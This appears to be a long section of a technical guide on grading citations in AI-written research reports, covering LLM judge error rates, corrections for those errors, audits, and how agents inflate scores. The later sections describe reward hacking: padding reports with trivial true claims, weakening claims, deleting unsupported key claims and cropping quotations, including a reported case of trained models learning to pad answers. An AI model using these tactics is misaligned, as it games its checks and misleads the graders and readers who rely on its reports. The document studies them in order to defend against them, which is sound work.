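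The cost of judging support can also limit how much anyone checks. For *HAGRID*, Kamalloo, Jafari and colleagues (2023) hired four experienced annotators to judge short answers that GPT-3.5 had written from Wikipedia passages. Deciding whether the cited passages supported an answer took three to five times as long as deciding whether the answer was informative. The work took about 1,400 hours at $15.20 an hour, or roughly $21,000. The annotators judged all 4,532 answers for informativeness, but the budget allowed them to judge support for only 1,911.

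A flat rate per verdict underpays graders for checking citations and encourages them to rush, so Guan paid by the hour.

### Eight LLM judges and one adversarial report

LLM judges are far cheaper than people. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 with office and research assistants at grading school essays and biology answers. By the paper's rough estimate, the model took over a thousand times less time and money. On the essays, its scores were closer to experts' scores than the assistants' were, and on the biology answers they were about as close. However, grading an essay is a different task from checking a citation.

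*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* measures the errors graders make when checking citations. Its PricewaterhouseCoopers team built one long report on 25 topics, including beekeeping and black holes, and altered about 60% of the claims with errors such as wrong dates, invented details, reversed causes and links to the wrong page. In one claim, the team changed the definition of a Taylor series from an infinite sum, as in the cited textbook, to a finite one.

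Software then extracted 624 claim-citation pairs. Each pair needed one verdict on relevance and one on support, for a total of 1,248 decisions. Six language models labelled all of them. A human reviewer checked every label and settled the 378 cases where the models disagreed.

The team tested eight judges against these labels. The most expensive, Claude Opus 4.6, cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, GPT-OSS-120B. F1 in the table combines the share of accepted citations that were good with the share of good citations that the judge accepted. The last two columns show how often each judge made each kind of mistake about support, calculated from the paper's F1 scores, kappas and pass rate.

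| Judge | Relative cost | F1 for support | Bad citations accepted | Good citations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.65 | 2% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.72 | 10% | 19% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.71 | 5% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.67 | 14% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3 | 0.71 | 10% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.67 | 2% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.73 | 3% | 37% |
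| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.75 | 3% | 32% |

On support, the team found no statistically distinguishable winner, because the confidence intervals of all eight judges overlap. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 0.68 to 0.82 and the one for GPT-OSS-120B from 0.56 to 0.72. Checking for overlap is a cautious test, and since all the judges graded the same pairs, comparing them pair by pair might well have separated the best from the worst. Price was a poor guide to accuracy here. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite cost less than a twentieth as much as Opus 4.6 and had almost the same F1.

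Graders with similar F1 scores can also differ in which kind of error they make more often. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.4-mini are only 0.02 apart, but GPT-OSS-120B rejected 54 of the 115 supported claims and accepted 12 unsupported ones, while GPT-5.4-mini rejected 21 supported claims and accepted about 71 unsupported ones.

On average, the eight judges rejected roughly 86% of the most subtly altered claims, such as those that credited the wrong person or mixed true and false details, and nearly 100% of claims turned into their opposites. They erred mainly by being too strict, rejecting 18% to 47% of the claims that the sources did support, depending on the judge. This may be partly because they were instructed to fail any fact that was "contradicted, missing, or unverifiable".

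All these results come from one adversarial document in which only 18.4% of the claims were supported, so the false negative rates (the shares of good citations rejected) are based on just 115 claims. The alterations don't fully explain the low support rate. If about 250 claims were left unaltered and at most 115 of those had support, more than half of the unaltered claims also had bad citations.

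The labels may favor two of the eight judges, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4.6, because both were among the six models that produced the first labels. On the support questions where the six disagreed, each model matched the reviewer's final label only 43% to 67% of the time, so a single LLM judge may do little better than chance on hard claims like these.

### Correcting a score for the judge's mistakes

A judge that rejects many good citations makes a report look worse than it is. The size of the effect depends on the judge's two error rates. A claim passes either because it is supported and the judge recognises this, or because it is unsupported and the judge misses the problem:

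observed rate = true rate × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate)

Suppose a judge passes 60% of the HomeSafe report's claims, and it is known to accept 5% of bad citations and reject 30% of good ones. Those rates are close to GPT-5-mini's in the table. The true rate is then (0.60 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.30) = 0.55 / 0.65, or about 85%. For every 100 claims, the verdicts would look like this, with rounding:

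| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 59 | 26 | 85 |
| Unsupported | 1 | 14 | 15 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Nearly all the claims this judge accepts are good, but so are about two thirds of the claims it rejects. An agent that deleted every rejected claim would remove 26 good claims along with 14 bad ones.

A grader can't tell from a judge's error rates alone how far to trust a single "supported" verdict, because that also depends on the report. In the adversarial document, where most claims were unsupported, GPT-5-mini accepted 102 claims, about 25 of them wrongly.

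With these error rates, a perfect report would score 70% and a report with no supported claims would score 5%. Even a perfect report could reach a pass mark of 80% only by luck. A true gap of 10 points between two reports would shrink to 6.5.

Grader errors matter most under rules that reject a whole report for one failure. If a report has ten critical claims, all well supported, a judge that passes each well-supported claim 70% of the time has about a 3% chance (0.7^10) of passing all ten. This assumes the judge's errors are independent, but even if they aren't, a person should confirm a failure before the report is rejected for it.

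The corrected rate is only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate it. If the 30% came from a test with 115 supported claims, as in the benchmark, sampling error alone means the real figure could be anywhere from about 22% to 38%. The corrected rate for the HomeSafe report could then be anywhere from 75% to 97%.

Error rates also vary with the material. A judge that rejects 30% of good citations to long PDFs may reject only 15% when the agent supplies short quotations. If 85% of the citations from each of two agents are good, the agent that cites PDFs would score 60% and the one that quotes would score 73%. Applying the same correction to both scores would widen the gap. The same problem affects published comparisons such as the one by Onweller and colleagues, since their judge may have been stricter with some models' sources than with others'.

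The safest approach is to measure the judge on the reports it will grade. A person can check, for example, 50 randomly chosen claims that the judge accepted and 50 that it rejected. Suppose the judge accepted 60% of all claims, and the person finds that 1 of the 50 accepted claims is unsupported and 30 of the 50 rejected ones are supported. The estimated share of supported claims is then 0.60 × 0.98 + 0.40 × 0.60, or about 83%. This method needs no outside benchmark, but it assumes that the person is right. Guan's three students reached a kappa of only 0.68 when they sorted claims into full, partial and no support, and all three chose different labels on 11 of the 765 claims.

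### Choosing a judge for each criterion

Using different models for different checks can save money. On relevance, GPT-5-mini had the highest F1 of the eight judges, 0.91, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest, 0.70, at 14 times the price. A grader could reasonably use GPT-5-mini to check whether pages are on topic and a different model to judge whether they support the claims.

The best judge of support depends on whether people recheck the claims it rejects. If they do, a strict judge does little harm, because it lets few bad citations through and people can correct its false negatives. GPT-OSS-120B would suit this at the lowest price, but it would send almost half of the good claims to a person. If nobody rechecks, a judge with more balanced errors, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gives more accurate scores. A lenient judge is also riskier when an agent trains on its verdicts, since the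 agent can learn which bad citations get through.

Asking a second model to review the first one's rejections could also save money if the two make different mistakes. GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same verdict on 93.6% of decisions, so using both would add little. GPT-5.4-mini and Sonnet 4.6 agreed on 76.9%. When two models disagree, a person should decide, as the reviewer did in the benchmark.

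### Putting several checks in one call

LLM judges usually cost more for the text they read than for the verdict they write. Suppose the HomeSafe report has 150 claims that cite 50 pages of 6,000 words each, with three claims per page. With one call per claim, the judge reads 900,000 words of source text. With separate calls for relevance and support, as the benchmark used, it reads 1.8 million. With one call per page, covering all three claims and both questions, it would read only 300,000.

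It is less clear whether batching makes verdicts worse. Dev and colleagues used now-old models, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, to compare a single call containing the whole rubric with other set-ups, including one call per required point. The single call was generally the most accurate. On biology answers with up to 22 required points, the smaller models seemed to do better with one call per point, but the difference could be due to chance.

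Those results don't transfer directly to citations. Dev and colleagues measured how far each answer's final score was from the experts' score, so if the judge wrongly credited one point and wrongly refused another, the mistakes cancelled out. In a traceability check, the same two mistakes would lead the agent to keep one bad citation and lose one good one. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* names batching as a likely saving but leaves its effect on accuracy open.

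A judge that checks several claims at once might use evidence for one to support another. Asking for a separate passage and verdict for each claim should reduce this risk. Before switching to checking claims together, the grader can run a few hundred claims both ways and have a person settle the cases where the verdicts differ. Prompt caching, which model providers offer, saves money by storing a page once and reusing it across calls, so each claim can still be checked separately.

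### Checking only claims that could change a score

Another way to reduce checking is to skip claims that don't affect the result. *CompareDR* uses this approach on 360 reports from nine research systems. An LLM judge, GPT-5.5, first scores each report from 1 to 5 on every criterion without opening any sources. It can then request one narrow check per criterion, but only if the answer could change the score. The judge must quote the claim exactly, state what is uncertain about it, and explain how the score depends on the answer. For criteria mainly about evidence, it must request one representative check if the report contains anything suitable.

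A cheaper model, a version of DeepSeek, opens the links in the paragraph that contains the claim. If those aren't enough to judge the claim, it runs a limited search. It reports separately on whether the cited source supports the claim and whether other evidence does, so a bad citation still counts as bad even if the search finds a better source. GPT-5.5 then revises or keeps its score.

A report by Gemini described a method for removing alcohol from wine and cited a study for the method's temperatures and complete recovery of aroma. The study was about a different technology with different operating conditions, so the report's evidence score fell from 4 to 3. A report by OpenAI had its score raised from 4 to 5 after a check confirmed a technical explanation in it.

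These checks didn't improve the judge's agreement with a human reviewer, who chose the better report or declared a tie for 80 pairs of reports. CompareDR's judge agreed with the reviewer on 69 pairs when its scores included the checks and on 69 when they didn't. This may reflect a limitation of the test more than of the checks. The reviewer worked from the question, the definitions of the scoring dimensions and the two reports, so a citation error that showed up only in the source could easily have had no effect on the choice. A better test would count how many planted citation errors the checks find.

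The bigger weakness is that the judge has to suspect a claim before anyone checks it. "HomeSafe cut readmissions by 18%" sounds plausible and comes with a link to a journal, so a judge could give the report a high score and use its one check on another claim. CompareDR describes its method as a check of consequential claims, not an exhaustive audit of the facts. The checks also introduced some errors. A few got publication years wrong, and others led to lower scores because a source wouldn't open.

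Selective checking can also use a lot of tokens. The checking model used 108 million, about 300,000 per report, or 16% of the recorded total. Much of the rest went to comparing reports with each other, which a traceability criterion doesn't require.

For the HomeSafe report, it would be safer to decide which claims matter before reading it. The person who writes the rubric can require a check of the main result, its patient group and any claim behind a recommendation. The judge could then request further checks but couldn't skip the required ones.

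### Random audits

In a random audit, the grader draws claims at random once the report is finished and a person checks them, so the selection doesn't depend on anyone's suspicions. If 10% of the claims are bad, each draw has a 90% chance of being fine, and the chance that 20 draws all miss the bad claims is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The grader needs 29 draws to have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad claim.

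| Share of bad claims | Chance that 20 checks find none | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 149 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 20% | 1% | 14 |

The table assumes a very long report. If a report has 150 claims, 15 of them bad, and the grader never draws the same claim twice, 20 checks will miss every bad claim about 10% of the time. 26 checks are enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

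At Guan's speeds, 29 checks take about 15 minutes with passages and 4 minutes with anchored spans. If the checker also has to find each passage and needs three minutes per claim, the 29 checks take nearly an hour and a half.

An audit is a good way to find widespread problems in a report but a poor way to find rare errors. If the false claim about readmissions is the only bad one among 150, a random sample of 20 will miss it 87% of the time. Even when 20 checks find nothing wrong, up to 14% of the claims could still be bad at the usual 95% confidence level. If the audit finds a bad citation, any others are still in the report, so the grader should check more claims or send the report back.

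An LLM judge can't simply replace the human checker. If it rejects 30% of sound citations, it will almost certainly reject at least one in a sample of 29, even when all of them are sound.

Checking by hand and grading with a judge work better together. Suppose a person checks the ten most important claims in the HomeSafe report and the judge from the worked example grades the other 140. If 85% of those 140 are supported, the judge will reject about 56 and accept 84, of which about one will be unsupported. The person then rechecks the 56 rejected claims, which brings the total checked by hand to 66 instead of 150. At 31 seconds per claim, that takes 34 minutes instead of 78.

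In another ten minutes, the person could check a random sample of 20 accepted claims. Only about one bad claim is expected among the 84, so the sample should rarely contain two. If it does, the judge probably accepts bad claims more often than its test results suggested, and the person should check the remaining accepted claims.

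## Raising the score with easy, repeated or over-cited claims

An agent can raise its score without fixing unsupported claims by adding easy claims that pass. Suppose the HomeSafe report makes ten substantive claims and its sources support six of them, so it scores 60%. The agent then adds 30 claims such as "hospitals treat patients" and "nurses can use telephones", each with a real source. Now 36 of 40 claims pass and the score is 90%, but the report still contains the same four unsupported claims.

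If 6 of a report's 10 claims are supported, adding *n* supported claims raises the supported share to (6 + *n*) / (10 + *n*), so adding ten is enough to reach a pass mark of 80%. Padding also weakens random audits. A checker who draws five claims at random has a 2% chance of missing all four unsupported claims in the original report and a 57% chance after 30 supported claims are added.

### How verdicts become a score

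The supported share, or precision, is the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims. An agent can get 100% by making a single safe claim. Citation coverage is the share of checkable sentences that have a citation, so an agent can raise it by adding bad links. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) multiplies coverage by a measure of citation quality. An agent that cites only three of ten checkable sentences scores 0.3, even if those citations are perfect. This discourages agents from leaving hard claims uncited, but adding 30 trivial claims with good citations would still raise the score.

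SAFE, the 2024 fact-checking method, uses a target number of supported claims, *K*, to discourage short answers. Song and colleagues adopted its formula for VeriScore. If *S* of a report's *N* claims are supported, then

precision *P* = *S* / *N*

recall *R* = the smaller of *S* / *K* and 1

F1@K = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), or 0 if *S* is 0

F1@K is a kind of average of precision and recall that stays close to the lower of the two. With *K* = 10, the original HomeSafe report has a precision and a recall of 0.6, so its F1@K is 0.60. The padded report has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, so its F1@K is about 0.95. The first four trivial claims are enough to bring recall to 1, and the other 26 still raise precision.

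Padding raises the score even more when the target is higher. With *K* = 64, the same 30 claims raise it from 0.16 to 0.69. The choice of *K* also affects real models' scores. *HalluLens* (2025) gives GPT-4 Turbo 95.0 out of 100 with a target of 64 and 66.4 with a target of 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision in that comparison, 92.8, but scored only 73.5 with a target of 64.

Song and colleagues set *K* to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they test, so if every model pads its answers, the target rises too. Test prompts can also encourage length. Like SAFE, *FactAlign* (2024) ends each prompt by asking for as many details and examples as possible. According to *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an answer gets a high F1@K "only by being both highly factual and sufficiently detailed". But F1@K counts any supported claim as detail,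 including the padded report's "nurses can use telephones", so padding can still raise the score.

### Obvious and repeated claims

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, tested two ways of inflating a score: stating facts that are true of almost anyone, and repeating a safe fact in different words. A biography of Joe Biden that says ten times that he is human gets a perfect FActScore.

The team wrote a few biographies in each style by hand, used the language model Mistral 7B to generate more, and fine-tuned Mistral and the much weaker GPT-2 on the results. Then they asked both models for biographies in the usual way and scored those biographies with and without Core, their filter for obvious and repeated claims.

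| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core | SAFE | SAFE with Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% | 84.8% | 29.6% |
| Mistral, repetition | 78.0% | 21.9% | 80.6% | 14.5% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% | 70.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-2, repetition | 35.4% | 5.4% | 36.0% | 4.4% |

GPT-2 scored far higher on FActScore by stating obvious facts than Mistral did by writing ordinary biographies. Repeating claims didn't work for GPT-2, probably because a model has to generate a true claim about a person before it can repeat it.

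In another test, Jiang and colleagues falsified about half of the supported claims in good biographies and then added obvious or repeated sentences. With enough padding, the falsified biographies got a higher FActScore than the originals, but they never scored higher when Core was used.

Core runs after the text is split into claims and before the claims are checked. It gives each claim a weight based on how surprising it is, then picks the set of claims with the largest total weight in which no claim implies another. The weight is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the claim given a list of stock facts, which for biographies might include "this person exists" and "this person is famous". A claim with a probability of 95% gets a weight of 0.05, and one with 2% gets 3.9. Core drops claims that follow directly from a stock fact.

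For the HomeSafe report, a rubric author could write stock facts such as "HomeSafe is a hospital programme" and "hospitals employ nurses". The filter would then remove most of the 30 trivial claims, but the agent could replace them with the number of beds in each participating hospital. These bed counts would pass because they are distinct and hard to guess. Jiang and colleagues offer an optional relevance check that gives claims from irrelevant sentences a weight of zero.

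The filter also changes the scores of ordinary answers, so scores with and without it are not comparable. On medical questions, it lowered Mistral's normal score under SAFE from 83.4% to 71.3%, perhaps because the claims it removed were easier to get right than the ones it kept.

Jiang and colleagues deliberately trained small models to cheat. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, later saw padding emerge when they trained Llama 3.1 8B to get good VeriScore verdicts. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. Its answer described him as an immigration attorney, included a disclaimer that it had few details about his work, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

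When Chen and colleagues rewarded a model only for the share of its claims that were supported, that share rose from 45.0% to 69.7% across six test sets. But GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the new answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. When the researchers also rewarded the number of supported claims, the share rose to 74.5% and their average number rose from 23.5 to 38.3, but GPT-4o preferred the new answers only 36.9% of the time. The extra claims were often general statements with little bearing on the question.

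To fix this, they added a bonus for answers that a language model judged better than a reference answer. With this bonus and the reward for the share of supported claims, 68.1% of claims were supported and the model preferred the new answers 54.4% of the time. When they also added a large reward for the number of claims, the preference rate fell back to 45.7%, so the bonus limits padding only if its weight is high enough.

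### Empty phrases that change the verdict

Padding can also affect the verdict when the grader doesn't split a text into claims. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six automatic checkers that score a whole summary against its source. For padding, they chose the phrase "the document discusses" after looking for word pairs common in high-scoring summaries. They also tried a sentence asserting that the summary agreed with the document.

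Adding either phrase to a summary raised most checkers' scores by 0.1 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as correcting a factual error. Four of the six checkers gave the phrases alone scores over 0.2 higher than the real summaries. In one example, which Ramprasad and Wallace say they picked for effect, the score for the statement that the PlayStation 4 came out in the UK on 29 November 2013 rose from 0.33 to 0.76.

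GPT-4o mini was the only general-purpose LLM judge among the six checkers. The phrases hardly affected it, so this trick is probably less of a risk for graders that use current LLM judges. However, when the team altered the source documents to contradict well-known facts, the judge preferred a true but unsupported summary to a supported one in 3% of cases, compared with 0.2% for unaltered documents. The sample criterion already bars outside knowledge, but someone should test whether the judge follows that rule.

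### More citations than a claim needs

An agent can attach ten links to a claim and hope that one of them works. If a claim passes when any of its sources does, the judge also has ten chances to accept a bad one. A judge that wrongly accepts 5% of bad citations will accept at least one of ten bad ones about 40% of the time, if its errors are independent. Extra links also give a person checking the claim more to read.

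Long source lists can also make a report look better founded than it is. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited several commercial search and research systems and found that those with many links often listed sources their text never cited. For Perplexity's deep research mode, 97.5% of the relevant statements had no support from any listed source.

Wan and colleagues use recall and precision to measure the quality of citations in answers about videos, where each citation points to a stretch of picture or sound. Recall is the share of claims that their citations together fully support. They describe precision as a test of whether each citation is "strictly necessary", but the formula counts every citation that supports its claim, even if the claim doesn't need it.

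Citation precision can be higher for redundant citations than for useful ones. Suppose the HomeSafe report says "Readmissions fell 18% among patients under 65" and cites the study and four news stories that repeat the figure. All five sources support the claim, so precision is 5 out of 5. If another sentence makes two claims and cites one good source for each, Wan and colleagues' method assigns both citations to both claims. Each source supports only one claim, so precision is 2 out of 4.

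The citation prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* is even more lenient. It accepts a source that supports only "some key points" of a statement, so an agent is not penalized for adding sources that each support only part of the statement.

A true necessity test removes one source at a time and checks whether the rest still support the claim. In the example with the news stories, any four of the five sources would support the claim, so a grader using this test would mark all five as unnecessary, even though the claim needs one of them. The grader can avoid this by leaving each surplus source out when it tests the next, and stopping when another removal would leave the claim unsupported. It should remove the news stories first, or it might discard the study and keep a journalist's summary of it.

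*DeepTRACE* applies the idea to the whole report and looks for the smallest set of sources that supports every statement. This finds real redundancy, but it can favour secondary sources. If one review article covers all the HomeSafe results, the original studies count as unnecessary. The method also compares every statement with every source, so a report with 150 claims and 50 sources needs 7,500 verdicts instead of about 150. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues needed about 80,000 verdicts for their audit, and their judge's verdicts had a correlation of only 0.62 with human ones.

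An extra citation can be useful even when one source would be enough. If two independent registers both show 40 hospitals, a reader has more reason to believe the number. A criterion could allow one extra source per claim if the agent labels it as independent confirmation, and deduct points for any other extra sources that add nothing.

### Vague claims

An agent can also raise its score by weakening its claims. If the study doesn't support "HomeSafe cut readmissions by 18%", the agent can write "HomeSafe may help some patients stay out of hospital". Almost any article about the programme supports the weaker claim, including an interview with one satisfied patient. The weaker claim doesn't follow from the stock facts about HomeSafe, so a filter like Core could easily keep it.

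Some hedges make a claim more accurate, so penalising all of them would be a mistake. "Readmissions fell 18% among patients under 65, with no significant change overall" is more cautious and more informative than the original claim. The grader can distinguish useful hedges from empty ones by asking what result would have made the claim false. A significant overall change would have contradicted the claim about readmissions, but it is hard to think of any trial result that would contradict "may help some patients". A criterion can also require every claim about results to give the size of the change, the patients it applies to and the comparison.

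### Leaving out the important claim

The easiest way to deal with an unsupported claim is to delete it. If the agent deletes the four unsupported claims from the original HomeSafe report, the supported share rises from 60% to 100%, even though one of the four may have been the main result.

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, measured how little FActScore changes when an answer's key information is missing or wrong. They had GPT-4o answer 6,733 questions and then make two altered versions of each answer, one without the most important information and one with it falsified. For example, an answer about the number of planets might list them all without giving the number eight. On questions with a single correct answer, the average FActScore was 82.6% for the original answers, 82.8% when the key information was missing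 and 76.6% when it was wrong.

Wanner and colleagues' alternative has a language model label each claim as vital, okay or less important, and scores only the vital ones. Falsifying the key information lowered the score from 72.8% to 48.7%. Deleting it lowered the score only to 72.2%, because the model labels only the claims still in the answer. To detect the omission, the researchers needed a separate list of vital facts drawn from source documents. Deletion lowered the share of those facts that appeared in the answers from 52.4% to 27.5%.

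They also tried flagging every answer with at least one unsupported vital claim. This caught 90% of the falsified answers but also flagged 45% of the originals, some of which may have contained real errors. It worked less well on answers to open-ended questions, which are more like research reports. There it flagged 74% of the falsified answers and 53% of the originals. Those answers had about 11 vital claims each, compared with 4 for questions with a single answer, so they had more chances to include an unsupported one.

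### Importance weights

Padding can still raise a report's score if the grader gives trivial claims less weight instead of ignoring them. If each substantive claim in the HomeSafe report has a weight of 5 and each trivial one a weight of 1, padding raises the score from 60% to 75%. The score stays at 60% only if trivial claims have no weight.

Wanner and colleagues leave open where the weights should come from. Two readers could reasonably disagree about whether cost matters more than readmissions, and a language model's ranking may not match either reader's. The rubric author should therefore set the weights of the main claims before seeing the report.

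Weights alone don't prevent omissions, because a deleted claim has no weight. The table compares the scores for the original HomeSafe report, the padded version with 30 trivial claims, and a trimmed version without the four bad claims. The last row assumes that the rubric lists the ten substantive claims as required.

| Score | Original | Padded | Trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported share | 60% | 90% | 100% |
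| F1@K with *K* = 10 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Supported share, ignoring trivial claims | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Required claims made and supported | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The required list resists both tricks, but it gives the original and trimmed reports the same score, even though the trimmed one leaves out four bad claims that would mislead readers. A grader should therefore report the last two rows together.

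### Lists of required claims

A rubric can list the particular facts a report should include instead of setting a target number of facts. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) sets *K*, the target number, to the number of claims on a given list and counts only those claims towards recall, so the agent can't reach the target with claims that aren't on the list.

*Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) calls a bare target number "inherently brittle" and builds the list of facts automatically. Software retrieves documents on the question, a language model extracts facts from them, and a judge gives each fact two ratings from 1 to 5, one for relevance to the question and one for importance to the topic. Each rating is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the sum of the two is the fact's weight. Recall is the total weight of the facts that the answer covers,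 divided by the total weight of the list.

Suppose the HomeSafe list has three facts: the overall result (weight 2), the result for patients under 65 (1.75) and the number of hospitals (0.75). A report that leaves out only the overall result gets 2.5 / 4.5, or 56%. Without weights it would get 67%.

The list can include only what the search finds. If the search finds only the seller's publicity, the overall result won't be on the list, and a report that omits it can still get full marks. In Jafari and colleagues' test on biographies, the retrieved evidence supported only 6% to 14% of the models' claims, whereas Min and colleagues had found that 42% to 72% of claims from much older models were supported. The retrieved evidence and the lists built from it were therefore probably far from complete.

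A fixed list can also encourage padding, since an agent may write more to try to cover every point. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical questions and rewarded it for the weighted share of required points that its answers covered. In the table, a sentence counts as useful if it is necessary and correct, and the last column shows how often GPT-5.4 preferred the answer over the untrained model's.

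| Reward | Required points covered | Useful sentences | Average length | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – |
| Required points | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Same, with general criteria against padding and errors | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| Required points and useful sentences | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

A general criterion that "every part is needed" hardly helped. Checking each sentence worked much better, but it lowered coverage by about three points.

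To decide whether a sentence is necessary, Ryu and colleagues give each required point one credit and divide it equally among the sentences that address it. If one sentence in the HomeSafe report gives both readmission results, it gets two credits. If two others give the number of hospitals, each gets half a credit, and a sentence about telephones gets none. A language model then chooses the threshold, which is the number of credits a sentence needs to count as necessary. If the threshold is 0.6, neither sentence about the number of hospitals counts, although the report needs one of them.

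The method still did well in a test on 40 answers. The team deleted sentences, starting with those the method had classified as unnecessary, and coverage of the required points barely fell until 40% of the sentences were gone. Asking a model directly about necessity is less reliable. The grader's direct judgements of necessity correlated at only 0.53 with those of stronger models, compared with 0.70 for its judgements of correctness.

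The credits also depend on the list being complete. If the agent finds that HomeSafe patients died more often and the rubric author didn't know this, the sentence reporting it gets no credit and counts as padding. A person should review such sentences before the grader deducts points for them.

### Caps

A cap limits how much the agent can gain from volume. F1@K already caps recall, which stops rising after *K* supported claims, but adding easy claims can keep raising precision. Scoring a random sample of 20 claims doesn't prevent this, because on average about 90% of the claims sampled from the padded report will be good. If the agent chooses the 20 claims, it can choose the easiest.

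A limit on the report's length is more useful, but without a list of required claims, the agent can meet the limit by cutting hard claims and keeping easy ones. With a list, every trivial claim takes up space the agent needs for a required one. The limit must leave room for qualifications, or the agent may cut a qualification like "with no significant change overall" to save five words.

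## Real quotations that mislead: cropped context and selective evidence

An agent can drop a qualification from both the claim and the quotation. The full sentence in the HomeSafe study is "Readmissions fell 18% among patients under 65; there was no significant change overall." A report could claim that readmissions fell 18% under HomeSafe and quote only "Readmissions fell 18%". Software would find those words in the study, and they would seem to support the whole claim.

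Stricter matching doesn't prevent cropping. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) keeps a quotation only if it is one unbroken stretch of the source with at least two words and eight characters. This rule stops an agent from joining distant fragments with an ellipsis, but the cropped quotation passes because it is an unbroken stretch of three words and 21 characters.

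A judge that sees only the quotation, like the one in *Verifiable by Construction*, can even reward cropping. Under that judge's rules, the verdict on the HomeSafe claim improves as the agent quotes less:

| Quotation | Likely verdict |
|---|---|
| The whole sentence | Contradicted |
| "Readmissions fell 18% among patients under 65" | Partially supported |
| "Readmissions fell 18%" | Fully supported |

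Many cropped quotations are harmless, so banning them all would go too far. For *GRACE* (2026), a set of questions about Canadian law, a language model often quoted the opening words of a provision and the one subparagraph that applied, leaving out the text in between. The team considered these quotations legally valid and changed its matching rules to accept them. String matching can't distinguish them from crops that change the meaning, because the words in both appear in the source.

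Quotations can also mislead when nobody has cropped them. The agent may quote an advertisement, a novel or one side of a dispute as if it were established fact, or it may choose only the sources that suit its conclusion. A grader needs different information to notice each problem:

| Problem | HomeSafe example | What the grader needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping within a source | The quotation stops after "18%" | The rest of the sentence, and sometimes the rest of the study |
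| Presenting fiction, satire or a disputed statement as fact | The report quotes the seller's slogan "Nobody comes back" as a result | What kind of document it is, who is speaking and who disagrees |
| Selecting among sources | The report cites the one favourable trial out of six | The other five trials |

### Nine ways to distort a source

Cropping a quotation usually hides the fact that a claim goes further than its source. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, sort distorted citations into nine types and provide 1,453 labelled citations, 504 of them correct. The examples below are invented and refer to the full sentence from the HomeSafe study.

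| Type | Example | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric error | Readmissions fell 28% among patients under 65 | 85 |
| Opposite | Readmissions rose 18% among patients under 65 | 92 |
| Entity error | Emergency visits fell 18% among patients under 65 | 116 |
| Tortured phrase (an odd substitute for a standard term) | Infirmary comebacks fell 18% among patients under 65 | 47 |
| Over-generalization | Readmissions fell 18% | 74 |
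| Over-specific | Readmissions fell 18% among women under 65 | 61 |
| Partial evidence | Readmissions and costs fell among patients under 65 | 25 |
| No evidence | Nurses enjoy working for HomeSafe | 431 |
| Other | An error that fits no other type | 18 |

Eight language models received each citation with the relevant passage and the definitions of the types. With reasoning switched on, their macro-F1 was 0.92 to 0.97 when they only had to decide whether a citation was correct, and 0.47 to 0.60 when they also had to name the right type. They were best at recognising citations with no evidence, with an F1 of 0.92 to 0.99. Their F1 was 0.28 to 0.53 for over-generalization and 0.19 to 0.43 for partial evidence, though 25 examples are too few for a reliable score.

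The low scores for naming types matter little to a pass-or-fail criterion, because a judge that confuses two kinds of error still rejects the citation. The high scores for correct and incorrect are less reassuring than they seem, partly because 431 of the 949 incorrect citations were ones without evidence, which are the easiest to catch. More importantly, the models always received the passage that exposed the error. A judge can tell that "Readmissions fell 18%" is an over-generalization if it has the study's full sentence, but not if it has only the cropped quotation.

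Liu and colleagues also noticed that models, while reasoning, tended to correct a wrong name or an odd phrase and then judge the corrected citation. A grader could reduce this risk by making the judge copy the claim word for word before giving a verdict.

### How often human authors misquote

People also misrepresent sources. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, combined 28 studies and estimated that 25.4% of quotations were wrong and 11.9% were seriously wrong. "Quotation" here means any statement that relies on a cited source, whether or not it repeats the source's words.

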